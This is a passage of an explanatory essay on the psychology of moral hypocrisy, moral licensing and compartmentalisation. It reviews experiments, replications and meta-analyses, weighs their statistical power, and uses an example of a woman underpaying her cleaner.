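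In the first study, 26 of 64 dictators chose to let a coin decide. According to a seminar summary from the Tinbergen Institute (2013), all 26 got the result that favoured themselves. With a fair coin and honest reports, the probability of that is about one in 67 million. In a second study, people who made the choice for real money chose differently from those who made it with nothing at stake.

The third study bears most directly on self-deception. The researchers offered 32 dictators a coin toss whose result they could not rig, and only four (13 per cent) accepted, compared with 26 (41 per cent) in the first study, where dictators could fudge the result. People who sincerely mean to be fair and weaken only when the coin comes down the wrong way have no reason to avoid a coin they can't rig, because they don't expect to cheat. Neither do people who honestly believe that they toss fairly.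 The difference suggests that many coin-tossers in the first study wanted the appearance of fairness from the start and knew that they stood to gain from it.

This is good evidence, though it comes from comparing separate small studies. It also doesn't fully rule out self-deception, since a person can feel drawn to the riggable coin without admitting why. The researchers' other argument is weaker. They measured participants' values and found that the hypocrites scored high on Conformity, which includes living up to other people's expectations. Those who acted fairly in the first and third studies scored high on Universalism, a concern for the welfare of everyone. But someone who cares what other people think may care just as much about thinking well of himself.

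An earlier conference version of the paper had a fourth study and 320 participants in all, compared with 256 in the journal article. In that study, people behaved less hypocritically after learning how common hypocrisy was in the same situation (Walkowitz, Lönnqvist and Irlenbusch, 2013, *Moral hypocrisy*). This fits the idea that hypocrisy is a show for others, because a lucky toss impresses nobody once everyone expects cheating. The journal article omits the study, so its finding carries less weight than those of the other three.

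Both accounts may apply to some participants. Some of those who cheated in Batson's experiments gave themselves middling ratings, as people would if they were only partly aware of what they had done. The mirror seems to have changed what people did, even though it did not affect what anyone else could see. On the present evidence, conscious pretence explains most of the dishonest coin tosses, and people's reluctance to examine their own conduct may explain some of the comfort they feel afterwards.

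### Is it wrong to take the good task?

The philosopher Sie doubts that Batson's participants did anything wrong in taking the good task. She imagines two people who kneel at the same moment to help a stranger gather spilled groceries, and who both see an expensive-looking bracelet within reach. Snatching it would be awkward, and giving each an equal chance would seem natural. But if the second helper arrives just after the first has seen the bracelet, the first does not owe the latecomer a share in her luck. An equal chance would also not seem natural if both kneel together but a carton of cereal hides the bracelet from one of them, unless the two are good friends.

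Sie infers that the equal-chance principle applies in ordinary life when two people are indisputably in the same position. This may not be true of Batson's participant and the other person. Luck has put her in charge of the decision, she has no contact with the other person, and people do not usually toss a coin with strangers over every piece of good fortune. But by bringing up fairness, the experimenter hints that the two are equals. The situation is therefore ambiguous, and a rating of 4.4 may mean only that she thinks she could have been kinder. Similarly, a woman who buys a silk blouse she hardly needs might admit that it would have been kinder to give the money to charity, yet not think she had broken a moral rule.

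Sie's reply works well against the first experiment. It also suggests that, in the mirror experiment, the participants who said, without any reminder about equal chances, that there was no morally right way to divide the tasks may have been giving their honest opinion. But it does not excuse the false report of a toss, because a person who is free to take the good task still misleads others by claiming that a coin awarded it to her. Someone who accepts Sie's argument should therefore discount the 16 out of 20 but still count the 26 out of 26.

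Sie also concludes from the coin experiments that people will endorse a principle because someone has labelled it moral, even if they do not live by it in everyday life and have no duty to. This applies to the surveys as well. She thinks the experiments show that people care so much about morality that the label can lead them to misjudge what they ought to do and to deceive themselves about their motives.

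### Leniency towards oneself and one's group

Batson's participants judged only themselves. Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno added a comparison with the same act by someone else. In their experiment, participants could assign an easy task and a tedious one by a random procedure or as they saw fit (Northeastern University, 2007). About 88 per cent skipped the random procedure and took the easy task. They judged this much more mildly than other participants judged a stranger who had done the same.

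The researchers also told some participants in the experiment that the other person resembled them in a trivial, made-up way, and told others that the person did not. Participants excused people who supposedly resembled them as readily as they excused themselves.

A year later the same researchers asked people to judge an unfair act, either their own or a stranger's, while holding a random string of digits in memory. Northeastern University (2008) reports that people again judged themselves more leniently under normal conditions, but rated their own act as unfair as a stranger's when they had to remember the digits. Valdesolo and DeSteno concluded that people at first react badly to unfairness, whoever commits it, and then reason their way to excusing themselves.

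The 2007 experiment had 76 participants, or about 19 in each of its four conditions (oneself, a similar person, a dissimilar person and an unlabelled stranger). That was enough to detect an effect size (d) of about 0.9 four times out of five, but the experiment was likely to miss anything much smaller. In 2024 Robertson, Akles and Van Bavel repeated it online with 610 Americans in *Preregistered Replication and Extension of “Moral Hypocrisy”*. The Association for Psychological Science's *Making Sense of Moral Hypocrisy* describes the procedure. Participants guessed the number of dots on a screen, and the researchers assigned them at random to be "overestimators" or "underestimators". The participants talked about their new groups in a chat room. Then either they or another participant handed out the tasks, which were an easy 8-minute picture puzzle and 20 minutes of hard logic problems.

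The original pattern did not recur. Participants who had not volunteered for the hard task thought that they, members of their own group and members of the other group had all divided the tasks about equally fairly. Only people who identified strongly with their made-up group favoured its members.

A second experiment grouped its 606 participants by party, with about equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. This time participants did judge members of the other party to have acted less fairly than members of their own, and the strength of their political attachment made no significant difference. Party loyalty therefore affected how people judged the division of two dull chores, a matter unrelated to politics. Like the British survey answers about unpopular groups, this is a double standard rather than self-exemption.

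The replication failed to support the 2007 study's claim that a trivial, newly invented label is enough to make people in general excuse their own group for what they condemn in another. The results that the Association for Psychological Science reports compare only oneself, one's own group and the other group, so they don't test the study's other claim, that people judge themselves more mildly than an unlabelled stranger. FORRT's *Moral Hypocrisy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the study with one replication and the outcome "failed", which a reader could easily take to cover both claims.

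The evidence that people judge strangers more harshly than themselves is mixed. Participants judged members of the other group, who were also strangers, no more harshly than themselves, so only two experiments, both from one laboratory, support the claim. The design of those two experiments also probably inflates the gap. Only people who took the easy task could judge themselves for taking it, and presumably few people who think that wrong did so, whereas those who judged a stranger included some who would never have taken it.

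People sometimes judge themselves more harshly than others. In *Moral Hypercrisy in Close Relationships*, Weiss and Burgmer (2021) asked 1,019 participants across three studies about imagined transgressions and found that people judged close friends and romantic partners more leniently than themselves.

### A card game in a brain scanner

In March 2026 Valley Liu of the University of Science and Technology of China and colleagues published a study in *Cell Reports* that looked for the source of moral inconsistency in the brain. They focused on the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain that helps to weigh rewards, risks and social rules. According to *The neuroscience of hypocrisy points to a communication breakdown in the brain* (Dolan, 2026), 58 people lay in a scanner and played a card game in which they told a learner what number was on a hidden card, and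 earned more by lying. Then they watched someone else play the same game and rated that person's decisions on a scale from extremely immoral to extremely moral.

Profit strongly influenced participants' choices when they played, but they judged by honesty alone. In people whose conduct matched their judgments, the brain region studied showed similar patterns of activity in both tasks. In inconsistent people the patterns differed, and the region had weaker connections with areas that process rewards and moral rules when they made their own choices.

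In a second experiment, Liu's team gave half of 52 new participants electrical stimulation of the region through the scalp and the other half a sham version. Real stimulation disturbed the region and widened the gap between conduct and judgment. Nautilus' *Is this where morality lives in the brain* mistakenly reports that stimulation made participants more consistent. The mistake matters because it makes a cure for hypocrisy seem within reach.

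The second experiment is more informative because the researchers changed something in the brain and observed the effect, whereas a scan can only show that two things go together. But a study with 26 people in each group has a good chance of detecting an effect only if it is large (a d of about 0.8), so the reported difference may well be inflated. The gap can also widen because people lie more or because they judge others more strictly, and only lying more would make them worse people. Everyone played a single game about money and honesty, so nobody yet knows whether the region matters in the same way when a person breaks a promise or underpays a cleaner.

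Xiaochu Zhang, one of the researchers, says that inconsistent people are "biologically failing to consider and apply" their principles. This goes further than the data, because every difference in what people do involves some difference in their brains, including the difference between someone who forgets a principle and someone who ignores it for £5. Dolan lists among the study's limitations that inconsistency may be a deliberate strategy by people who profess high standards for the sake of their image. Batson and Lönnqvist had already disagreed about this, and the brain scans have not settled the question.

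### Imagined and real shocks

All these experiments involved modest sums or dull chores. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) had participants choose between earning money and sparing another person pain. According to Science News' *Shocking experiment shows talk is cheap*, which reported on a conference talk, participants in a scanner could earn a pound by giving a painful electric shock to someone in another room, or give up the money and spare the person. The shocks and the money were real. The shocks were priced on a graded scale, and participants could earn up to £200 in all.

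Other participants only imagined the choice. People were significantly more willing to hurt someone for money when the choice was real, according to *What we say and what we do* (2012), a summary from the laboratory, the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit. This is a reason to be wary of relying on survey answers, such as people's promises to pay extra for a sweater.

The same researchers also found that the more they told people about the imagined situation, the closer the imagined choices came to the real ones. Some of the gap therefore comes from picturing the situation badly, which counts against a cynical reading. A person who says "I would never hurt anyone for money" may be sincere but bad at predicting how the offer will feel when the money is in front of them.

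People's real choices can also differ from their imagined ones without being more selfish. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Make Different Moral Choices in Imagined Versus Real-Life Situations* reports that Dries Bostyn of Ghent University and colleagues found that people in real situations pay more attention to outcomes and less to absolute principles. Someone who breaks a rule to prevent greater harm departs from a principle, but hardly for selfish reasons.

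### Small stakes and unseen partners

The small stakes in most of these experiments have two opposite implications. A chance at $30 is a weak temptation, so people who will misreport a coin toss for it would presumably do so for more. But the wrong is also small, and many people who would misreport a toss to keep a raffle ticket would return a wallet. Batson's results don't show how many. The electric-shock experiment helps somewhat, because it shows that a real prospect of gain can influence people even when somebody gets hurt.

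The partner's anonymity matters at least as much. Dong's participants never met the person who would supposedly do the long arithmetic task, and that person did not exist, because the researchers had made everyone a distributor. Participants who suspected this had less reason to see their choice as unfair. Anonymity also removes anger, gratitude and reputation, which keep many people honest in ordinary life. Laboratory tasks are therefore useful for finding out what people do when they think nobody will know, but they are a poor guide to how often people make exceptions for themselves among those they will see again. Ruth knows her cleaner, who comes every Friday. That might shame Ruth into paying more, or give her years of small kindnesses to cite as a reason for paying less.

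Most of the experiments also compare groups, so, like the Geneva news items, they cannot show that any individual holds a double standard. Liu's team came closer by having the same people play and judge, as did Batson's by observing the coin flips.

A researcher also needs to know how the participant would defend her choice. Suppose she says that luck put her in charge of dividing the tasks, just as luck puts one passer-by next to the bracelet. Under the role-reversal test, this exception is legitimate if she would accept the dull task from a stranger who had the same luck. A researcher could ask her whether she would accept it before she learns which of them will divide the tasks, and then compare her answer with the task she takes.

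## Experiments on moral licensing

Ruth could defend the $10 wage without claiming it is fair. She gives to a food bank and drove a neighbour to hospital last winter, so she may feel she has earned some leniency. This is moral licensing, and if it is common, people's good conduct causes some of their bad conduct. Psychologists have published evidence for both moral licensing and its opposite, the moral consistency effect, in which people behave better after doing something good.

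*Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) describes the design that nearly all the experiments share. Researchers randomly assign people to two groups. One group does, recalls or imagines something good, while the other does something neutral. Both groups then face a choice, such as how much to give to charity or whether to cheat in a test. The result is called licensing if the first group behaves worse than the second, and consistency if it behaves better.

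Some researchers have compared people who recalled a good deed with people who recalled a bad one. If the second group then gives more to charity, its members may be making amends, and recalling the good deed may have had no effect. Researchers need a neutral group to distinguish this from moral licensing.

### Credits and credentials

Psychologists have proposed two mechanisms for licensing. The first, called moral credits, is that a good deed raises a person's view of herself above the level at which she feels comfortably moral, so she can then do something she knows is wrong and still feel moral. On this account, Ruth would admit that $10 is too little but think that the food bank makes up for it.

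The second explanation, called moral credentials, is that a good record changes how people interpret their later acts. If Ruth had marched for a higher minimum wage, she might decide that the $10 can't be exploitation, because she is not the kind of person who exploits people.

Theorists expect moral credits to carry over from one area of life to another. They expect people to hold back only when the later act is blatantly wrong and in the same area as the good deed, because that would look hypocritical. They expect moral credentials to work only when both acts belong to the same area and the later one is open to interpretation. For example, a man who has shown that he is not sexist can use that record to explain a doubtful hiring decision, but not a theft.

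Someone who spends moral credits knows she is breaking her principle, while someone who relies on moral credentials doesn't think she is. Neither defence does well under the role-reversal test. If Ruth were the cleaner, she would hardly accept $10 an hour because her employer was generous to a food bank or had once carried a placard.

### Monin and Miller's job applicants

Research on moral licensing began with experiments on prejudice. In the first experiment in *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (Monin and Miller, 2001), 200 students on the Princeton campus completed a short questionnaire. One group judged whether five statements about "most" women were right or wrong (such as "Most women are not really smart"), another judged the same statements about "some" women, and a third saw no statements. The "most" statements are easier to reject, and students rejected an average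 of 4.15 of the five, compared with 2.49 of the "some" statements.

All the students then imagined managing a small cement company in New Jersey. They needed someone to travel between building sites and bargain with foremen. They rated whether the job suited one sex better on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant no difference and 7 meant much better for men. Men who had rejected the "most" statements averaged 5.1, compared with 4.4 for men who had read the "some" statements and 4.6 for men who had read none. Women averaged 4.3 or 4.4 in every group. Monin and Miller had not predicted this difference between the sexes. They suspected that the statements had insulted the women, some of whom said afterwards that the questions annoyed them.

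To test whether reading sexist statements had simply made the men more sexist, Monin and Miller asked another 39 men to rate how ambiguous the statements were, without accepting or rejecting them. Reading the statements this way had no effect on these men's answers about the cement job.

In the second study, 132 students first chose one of five applicants for a job at a consulting firm. One applicant had the best grades from a prestigious college, and the researchers changed only the photograph and sometimes the name to make this applicant a white woman, a black man or a white man. The other four were always white men. Half the students then answered the question about the cement company. The other half imagined being the police chief of a small, all-white town whose officers had made a black colleague so unwelcome that he left, and said whether a vacancy suited a particular ethnicity. On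 the second question, students who had been able to pick the woman or the black man leaned further towards a man or a white officer, averaging 4.8 compared with 4.4 for the others. This time both sexes showed the effect.

The students do not seem to have been balancing their choices by giving one job to a woman and the next to a man, because those who had picked a white man for the first job did not then lean towards a woman or a black officer for the second. Monin and Miller also point out that choosing the woman for the first job was little proof of being unprejudiced, since she was so much better qualified than the other candidates that rejecting her would have hurt the firm. Yet choosing her seems to have been enough to make students more willing to favour a man for the second job.

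The "bad" behaviour in these studies is fairly mild. The averages moved by about half a point, towards an opinion that the scenario made easy to defend. A student who thinks foremen will bully a saleswoman, but says so only after showing that he is not sexist, may have become franker without becoming more prejudiced. This is close to Monin and Miller's own account, in which credentials reduce the fear of expressing an opinion without changing the wish to express it.

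### Writing about one's own virtues

The best-known experiments on moral credits come from Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin (2009). They told students the study was about handwriting and had them copy nine words, then use the words in a story about themselves. The words described good traits, bad traits or neutral things. Students who had written about their good traits later pledged less to charity than the neutral group. In another version, students imagined managing a factory, and those who had written about their good traits ran its pollution filters for less of the time than the neutral group.

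With only 14 to 17 people per group, the estimates were very imprecise. Compared with the neutral group, the effect sizes (d) were 0.62 for donations and 0.59 for the filters, but both 95 per cent intervals ran from about −0.1 to 1.3, so an effect of zero remained possible.

Blanken and colleagues (2014), in *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect*, repeated two earlier experiments in three studies, with 105 Dutch students, 150 Dutch students and 940 Americans online. They found no licensing in any of the three. Combining their results with the two originals gave an average effect size of d = 0.07, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.35.

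In the replications, between 44 and 56 per cent of participants ignored the instructions, writing about somebody else or using the words in the negative ("I am neither a very caring nor compassionate individual"), so they may not have felt especially virtuous. But the researchers still found no licensing when they looked only at participants who had followed the instructions.

In the American sample, people who had written about their bad traits donated more than both the neutral group and those who had written about their good traits. Without the neutral group, a researcher would have seen only that people who wrote about good traits gave significantly less than those who wrote about bad ones, and might have reported moral licensing.

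The same kind of exercise has also produced the opposite result. Ferguson and colleagues note that in a 2009 study by Aquino's team, writing about their own moral traits made people more helpful.

### From 0.87 to almost nothing

Ferguson and colleagues give Monin and Miller's original effect as d = 0.87, but this figure matches only the result for men in the first study, where the reported test statistic implies a d of about 0.88. The second study, which included both sexes and both scenarios, implies about 0.44. A later run of the police scenario with 191 students, which Monin and Miller describe in their discussion, implies roughly 0.55.

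*Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues, 2016) repeated the experiment, along with others, in many laboratories, mainly to find out whether student participants get worse as the semester goes on. With 3,286 people, the credentials effect was d = 0.15, about a sixth of the original 0.87. A sample of that size makes chance an unlikely explanation, so this counts as a successful replication of a much smaller effect. If answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.87 means that about 81 per cent of people with credentials lean further towards the man than the average person without them. At 0.15 the figure is 56 per cent, and with no effect it would be 50 per cent.

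Blanken's team averaged 91 licensing studies in a 2015 meta-analysis and found an average effect of d = 0.31. Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch found almost the same average (0.32) in 2017 with a slightly larger set.

These three numbers have very different consequences for anyone planning an experiment. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5 per cent threshold, a researcher needs about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² people in each group. The 1.96 comes from the threshold and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent. The top of the fraction is about 15.7, so the calculation is short:

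| If the true effect (d) is | 15.7 divided by d² | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | 15.7 / 0.757 | 21 |
| 0.31 | 15.7 / 0.096 | 164 |
| 0.15 | 15.7 / 0.0225 | about 700 |

The median experiment in Ferguson and colleagues' collection had 84 participants, or about 42 per group. That is twice as many as a researcher would need if the effect were as large as first reported. But if the true effect is 0.31, an experiment of that size has less than a one in three chance of detecting it. Most licensing experiments should therefore have failed to find the effect, yet journals published many that found it.

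Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, tried to correct the average effect for missing null results using two methods. The first relies on the tendency of publication bias to make effects look larger in less precise studies. It fits a line to this relationship and uses it to estimate the effect that a perfectly precise study would have found. The second estimates how much more likely significant results are to get into the data than null ones, then calculates the average effect that would have produced the published results after that filtering.

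The first method gave d = −0.05 and the second gave d = 0.18. Kuper and Bott suspected that the true effect lay between the two, but did not settle on a number. They concluded that publication bias had probably inflated both the size of the effect and the strength of the evidence for it.

### Twenty-three years later

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Licensing via Credentials*, repeated Monin and Miller's second study online with 932 Americans, submitting their plan for review before they collected any data. In the police scenario the effect was close to zero (d between 0.02 and 0.08, depending on which participants they included). In the cement scenario it was reversed (d between −0.38 and −0.50): people who had been offered a female star candidate were less inclined to favour a man afterwards. Chambers (2024), the editor who assessed the study, called it a "resounding non-replication"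 in *No reliable evidence of a 'moral credential' effect*.

A sample of 932 people is too small to distinguish the police result of 0.08 from the 0.15 in *Many Labs 3*. The cement result, however, is sizeable and contradicts the original.

Xiao and colleagues also tested the theory's requirement that credentials come from the same area as the later act. They found no evidence that credentials from a different area worked less well, but this means little because neither kind produced licensing.

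One of the reviewers, Štěpán Bahník, suggested that the meaning of the first task may have changed. Students in 2001 may have felt they were choosing the star despite her sex or his race, while participants today may feel they are choosing the star because of it. In the new study, people picked the female or black star more often than the white man with the same qualifications, which fits his suggestion. If he is right, the original effect could have been real, and the experiment no longer recreates the situation that caused it. But researchers can offer this explanation for almost any failed replication, and it would not explain why the original effect was so much larger than the one *Many Labs 3* found in 2016.

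### When the second act is itself bad

Ferguson and colleagues objected that the earlier meta-analyses had included only studies by researchers who predicted licensing, leaving out similar experiments by researchers who expected one good deed to lead to another. They collected 217 comparisons between a good first act and a neutral one, covering 31,242 people, regardless of what the original researchers had predicted. The average effect was 0.04, not reliably different from zero, but it combines very different kinds of study.

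The average licensing effect was g = 0.25 in the 67 comparisons where the second behaviour was bad, such as cheating or discriminating, and g = 0.03 in the 109 where it was good, such as giving to charity. People who had done a good deed were thus a little more likely to do wrong afterwards, but no less likely to do good.

The remaining large group, 37 comparisons, came from research on the "foot in the door", a persuasion technique in which someone makes a small request before a larger one. In a 1979 study by Foss and Dempsey, people who had agreed to help promote a blood drive were more likely to sign up to give blood. The average for this group was −0.44, a consistency effect larger than the licensing effect. When Ferguson and colleagues corrected for missing studies, the consistency effect was about −0.47 by one of the two methods Kuper and Bott had used, and the other method showed no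 sign of bias. The licensing effect fell to between −0.04 and 0.004, so 0.25 is better read as an upper limit on its size.

Foot-in-the-door experiments differ from licensing experiments in that they usually ask for real help, and the second request is always bigger than the first. Someone who has just helped may also find it embarrassing to refuse. Monin and Miller suggested in 2001 that refusing a hard request after granting an easy one makes the earlier help look shallow, so people feel bound to continue. When the second act is ambiguous, however, the first makes it look innocent, so people feel freer. On this view, a clearly sexist second question should have made their students more careful.

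Ferguson and colleagues tested both theories of licensing against their data, and neither fit well. The credits theory predicts that people will hold back from a blatant wrong in the same area as their good deed, yet the average licensing effect in such cases was 0.25. Where the credentials theory predicts licensing, they found a small consistency effect (−0.16). Both tests relied on the assumption that failing to do good is more ambiguous than doing wrong. When the researchers instead judged individually whether each bad act had an innocent explanation, every average was close to zero, though the test of blatant wrongs then rested on only five comparisons.

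They also tested Effron and Conway's proposal that people become consistent when a task makes them think about what kind of person they are, and license themselves when they think only about the deed. The data did not support this either. Ferguson and colleagues mention a simpler possibility, from van de Ven and colleagues, that tempted people look for an excuse and a recent good deed is a convenient one. Cheating offers a direct reward, while giving nothing to charity only saves money, so doing something bad may be more tempting than failing to do something good. This is a guess, but it would explain why licensing appears only where there is something to gain.

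### Studies drawn at random

A meta-analysis can only average the studies that exist, and replication teams usually pick famous ones. In *Moral Licensing*, presented in October 2024, Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues describe a project that avoids both problems. They started with 224 articles connected with the 2015 meta-analysis or a 2016 review, and kept the experiments that used a good deed to produce licensing and could be run online. This left about 110 studies in 53 papers. Twenty-two doctoral students each replicated one study drawn at random, with a partner who checked the survey and the analysis. The team preregistered the replications and used samples 2.5 times as large as the originals.

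They left one study out of the totals because its statements about race had changed in meaning since 2011. The others yielded 25 findings:

| Result | Original studies | Replications |
|---|---|---|
| Moral licensing | 73% | 8% |
| Moral consistency | 4% | 20% |
| No significant effect | 24% | 72% |

Two of the 25 findings (8 per cent) replicated, one of them with only marginal significance. Effects were smaller than the originals in 80 per cent of cases, though 64 per cent were in the same direction.

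How strongly the null results count against licensing depends on what the replications could have detected. A replication of a study with 84 participants would have had 210, or 105 per group. If the true effect were 0.15, such a replication would find significant licensing about 19 per cent of the time and would almost never find a significant effect in the opposite direction. The replications found licensing less often than that, and they found the opposite effect, consistency, about as often as they would have been expected to find licensing. An average effect of 0.15 across this literature is therefore hard to reconcile with the results, although a few particular effects may be real.

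The audit also found that the typical original study had only a 59 per cent chance of detecting the effect it reported, and an 11 per cent chance of detecting the smaller effect that the replication found. Such studies could not have found licensing 73 per cent of the time without publication bias or selective reporting of analyses.

The two licensing effects that survived concerned bad behaviour (under-reporting income and a set of immoral acts), while the five consistency effects concerned environmental behaviour and charitable giving. This matches Ferguson and colleagues' finding that licensing occurs when the second act is bad, but two effects, one of them marginal, are weak support for it.

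All of the replications took place online, as the researchers acknowledge. If licensing depends on people meeting in person, the replications would have missed it.

### Whether someone is watching

Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, think that it does depend on that. They combined 115 experiments with 21,770 participants and had two coders rate how closely anyone had watched the participants. Someone alone at a computer counted as unobserved. Someone in a room with others, who did not look at the answers, counted as partly observed. Someone who gave answers directly to an experimenter counted as observed. The averages (g) were as follows, before and after a correction for publication bias:

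| Participants were | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Unobserved | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| Partly observed | 0.27 | −0.01 |
| Observed | 0.65 | 0.51 |

This would account for the audit's results. All of the audit's participants were alone at their own screens, so on these figures the researchers should have found almost no effect, whether or not the original effects were real in the laboratory. In Rotella and colleagues' data, online studies averaged an effect of 0.07 even before correction, while in-person studies averaged 0.30. The explanation also fits the failures of Xiao's team and of Blanken's third attempt. Blanken's first two attempts took place in a laboratory, but the students filled in paper questionnaires at separate desks or in cubicles, so nobody was watching them closely.

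But the figure for observed participants rests on only 11 effects and 546 people, or about 50 people per effect, and the interval around 0.51 runs from 0.00 to 0.79. Rotella and colleagues found the data about nine times as likely if there is an effect as if there is not, but one of their six checks with different starting assumptions slightly favored no effect. Corrections for publication bias are also least reliable with so few small studies. The audit's criticism that the original studies were underpowered applies to these 11 effects as much as to the others.

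Nobody randomly assigned the 115 experiments to be observed or unobserved, so those with an experimenter in the room may differ in other ways, such as when they were run or the kind of behaviour they measured. Rotella and colleagues found that observation still mattered after they allowed for location and publication, but this does not rule out other differences. A direct test would need four groups, with people doing either a good deed or a neutral act, with or without an observer. By the same calculation as before, detecting a difference of 0.51 between the observed and unobserved effects would take about 120 people per group, or 480 in all, which is fewer than the 11 observed effects already include.

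Earlier studies that directly tested whether licensing depends on who sees the two acts disagree. In Monin and Miller's third study, 30 students did the two hiring tasks. In one condition, a second experimenter handed out the police scenario, so students thought the person reading their second answer would not know about the first. They averaged 4.8, almost the same as the 4.9 of students who had a single experimenter, while students without credentials averaged 4.2. Monin and Miller inferred that credentials reassure people about themselves and not only about their reputation. With ten people per group, though, the study could hardly have distinguished a moderate difference from none. Ferguson and colleagues cite one study, by Kristofferson's team, in which licensing appeared only when both acts were public, and another, by Greene and Low, in which it appeared only when the second act was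 private. Across their own collection of studies, licensing did not differ reliably by whether the two tasks seemed to have the same audience.

The results for unobserved people test the idea of a private moral account more directly. If people kept a mental balance of good and bad deeds, it should not matter much whether anyone is looking, and the large majority of experiments, which involved little or no observation, should show at least some licensing. After correction, they show none. Rotella and colleagues put the odds against an unobserved effect at between roughly three to one and nine to one, depending on the analysis, and call the evidence about self-image inconclusive. That seems fair, because a very small private effect could still exist. But little evidence remains for the familiar idea that people save up virtue in order to spend it.

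Rotella and colleagues suggest instead that keeping a good reputation is easier than building one, so a person whom others have just seen doing good can do a little less without harming theirs. Licensing would then resemble the coin tosses in Lönnqvist's experiments, in which people seemed mainly to want to look fair. Ruth's gifts to the food bank would affect how she behaves among friends who know about them, but probably not how she behaves when she is alone on a Friday counting out her cleaner's money.

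### Water and electricity

Researchers have also reported licensing outside the laboratory, including in a study that asked people about their conduct during ordinary days. In the best-known field experiment, *For better or for worse?*, Tiefenbeck, Staake and colleagues (2013) measured water use daily and electricity use weekly in 154 apartments in one residential complex. Residents who received weekly feedback on their water use cut it by 6.0 per cent on average, but used 5.6 per cent more electricity than residents who got no feedback.

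The experiment has strengths that most laboratory studies lack. Meters recorded what people did at home as they went about their lives. The readings amount to 70 days of water use and nine weeks of electricity use per apartment, so the result does not depend on a single decision. Tiefenbeck and colleagues also ruled out the possibility that residents used more electricity because they had saved money on water.

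The researchers say only that the result is consistent with moral licensing and that the psychological process needs more research. A household that concentrates on one meter may instead pay less attention to the other, without feeling that it has earned the right to use more. The study covered only 154 apartments in one place, so the 5.6 per cent difference could also be partly due to which households happened to get the feedback.

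Reputation could also have played a part, since residents who received weekly reports on their water use knew somebody was reading the meter. That would fit Rotella and colleagues' account, but the experiment did not vary whether anyone was watching. Meter readings also cannot show whether a resident thought she ought to save electricity. If she cared about saving water but had no view about electricity, using more electricity did not violate her principles.

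## Experiments on how people keep a principle apart from their conduct

Compartmentalisation is psychologists' term for holding a principle and a conflicting belief or practice without bringing them to mind together. Ruth may think of exploited workers when she reads about a restaurant, and of her household budget on Fridays when she pays her cleaner $10, but never of both at once. She can pay her cleaner this way without thinking about her good deeds, whereas a person who licenses herself has to remember them when she does something worse.

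### Two explanations of compartmentalisation

The American psychologist Leon Festinger gave the best-known explanation in *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance* (1957). He argued that people find it unpleasant to hold two conflicting thoughts, a state he called cognitive dissonance, and that they try to reduce the discomfort much as a hungry person looks for food. They can change what they do, change one of the beliefs, or add a thought that softens the conflict. They can also avoid anything that would remind them of it. On this account, Ruth keeps her principle and her Friday payment apart because comparing them would be unpleasant.

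In "Logic for Equivocators" (1982), the philosopher David Lewis described a case that needs no such motive. He had once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs cannot all be true, but Lewis gained nothing by holding them. He explained that his beliefs were in fragments and that different situations called up different fragments, so he never used all three beliefs at once. When he finally put them together, he corrected them straight away. Ruth's newspaper might call up one fragment and her purse another.

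Both accounts predict that people will change something when they compare their principle with their conduct. If their beliefs are merely fragmented, they should make the change quickly and painlessly, and they shouldn't mind the comparison. If the conflict is painful, they should avoid the comparison, especially when it might require them to give something up. When they can't avoid it, they should change whatever is easiest to change, which will often be their description of the act. Both accounts can be true of the same person, since beliefs may become fragmented by accident and stay that way because it is convenient.

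The most famous evidence for Festinger's theory is weaker than it once looked. In 1959 he and Merrill Carlsmith had students spend an hour on dull tasks, then paid some of them $1 and others $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were fun. The 20 students paid $1 later rated the tasks 1.35 for enjoyment on average, on a scale from −5 to 5, and the 20 students paid $20 rated them −0.05. Festinger and Carlsmith reasoned that $20 was reason enough to lie, while students who had lied for $1 eased the conflict by deciding that the tasks had not been so bad.

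*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) tested a later version of this design with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories. Participants wrote an essay against their own opinion, and some of them felt free to refuse. The theory predicts that these participants will change their opinion more than the others, because they cannot blame the experimenter, but they did not. People who wrote against their opinion did shift compared with people who wrote on a neutral subject, though thinking up arguments for a view may persuade a person without any discomfort. Conflict between beliefs may still cause discomfort, but this design is not a reliable way to show it.

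### Judging two like cases side by side

*Fallible but improvable* (2026) describes the experiment that comes closest to Lewis's comparison of the street and the railway. Online, 1,313 people used a six-point scale to judge five pairs of cases that the researchers considered morally equivalent. People gave the two cases different ratings in 62 per cent of the pairs, though this figure includes differences of a single point.

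Everyone then judged the cases again in one of three ways:

| How people saw the cases the second time | Inconsistent pairs fully resolved | Inconsistent pairs unchanged | Average fall in total inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 38% | 37% | 23% |
| Both on one screen | 52% | 25% | 38% |
| Both on one screen, after a question about whether their first answers were consistent | 51% | 29% | 48% |

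Seeing both cases on one screen helped people resolve inconsistencies, with an effect size (d) of 0.27 compared with seeing them one at a time. The extra question made no reliable difference. This partly supports Lewis's account, because many people made their judgments consistent as soon as they saw the cases together, without being pressed. But 38 per cent of the inconsistencies disappeared even when people saw the cases separately, so some of the first answers were probably careless.

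Lewis's account has more trouble explaining the remaining inconsistencies. A quarter or more of the inconsistencies persisted when people saw the cases on a single screen, and some people acknowledged that their answers conflicted but left them unchanged. Nobody who noticed that their beliefs about Nassau Street conflicted would do that. The people who left their answers unchanged may have thought the two cases differed in a way the researchers had overlooked, since the researchers had decided which cases were equivalent.

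The participants could also correct these judgments without losing money or giving up a habit, whereas Ruth would have to find another $5 an hour. To learn whether people avoid a comparison that might require them to give something up, researchers need to offer them a chance to avoid it.

### Choosing not to know

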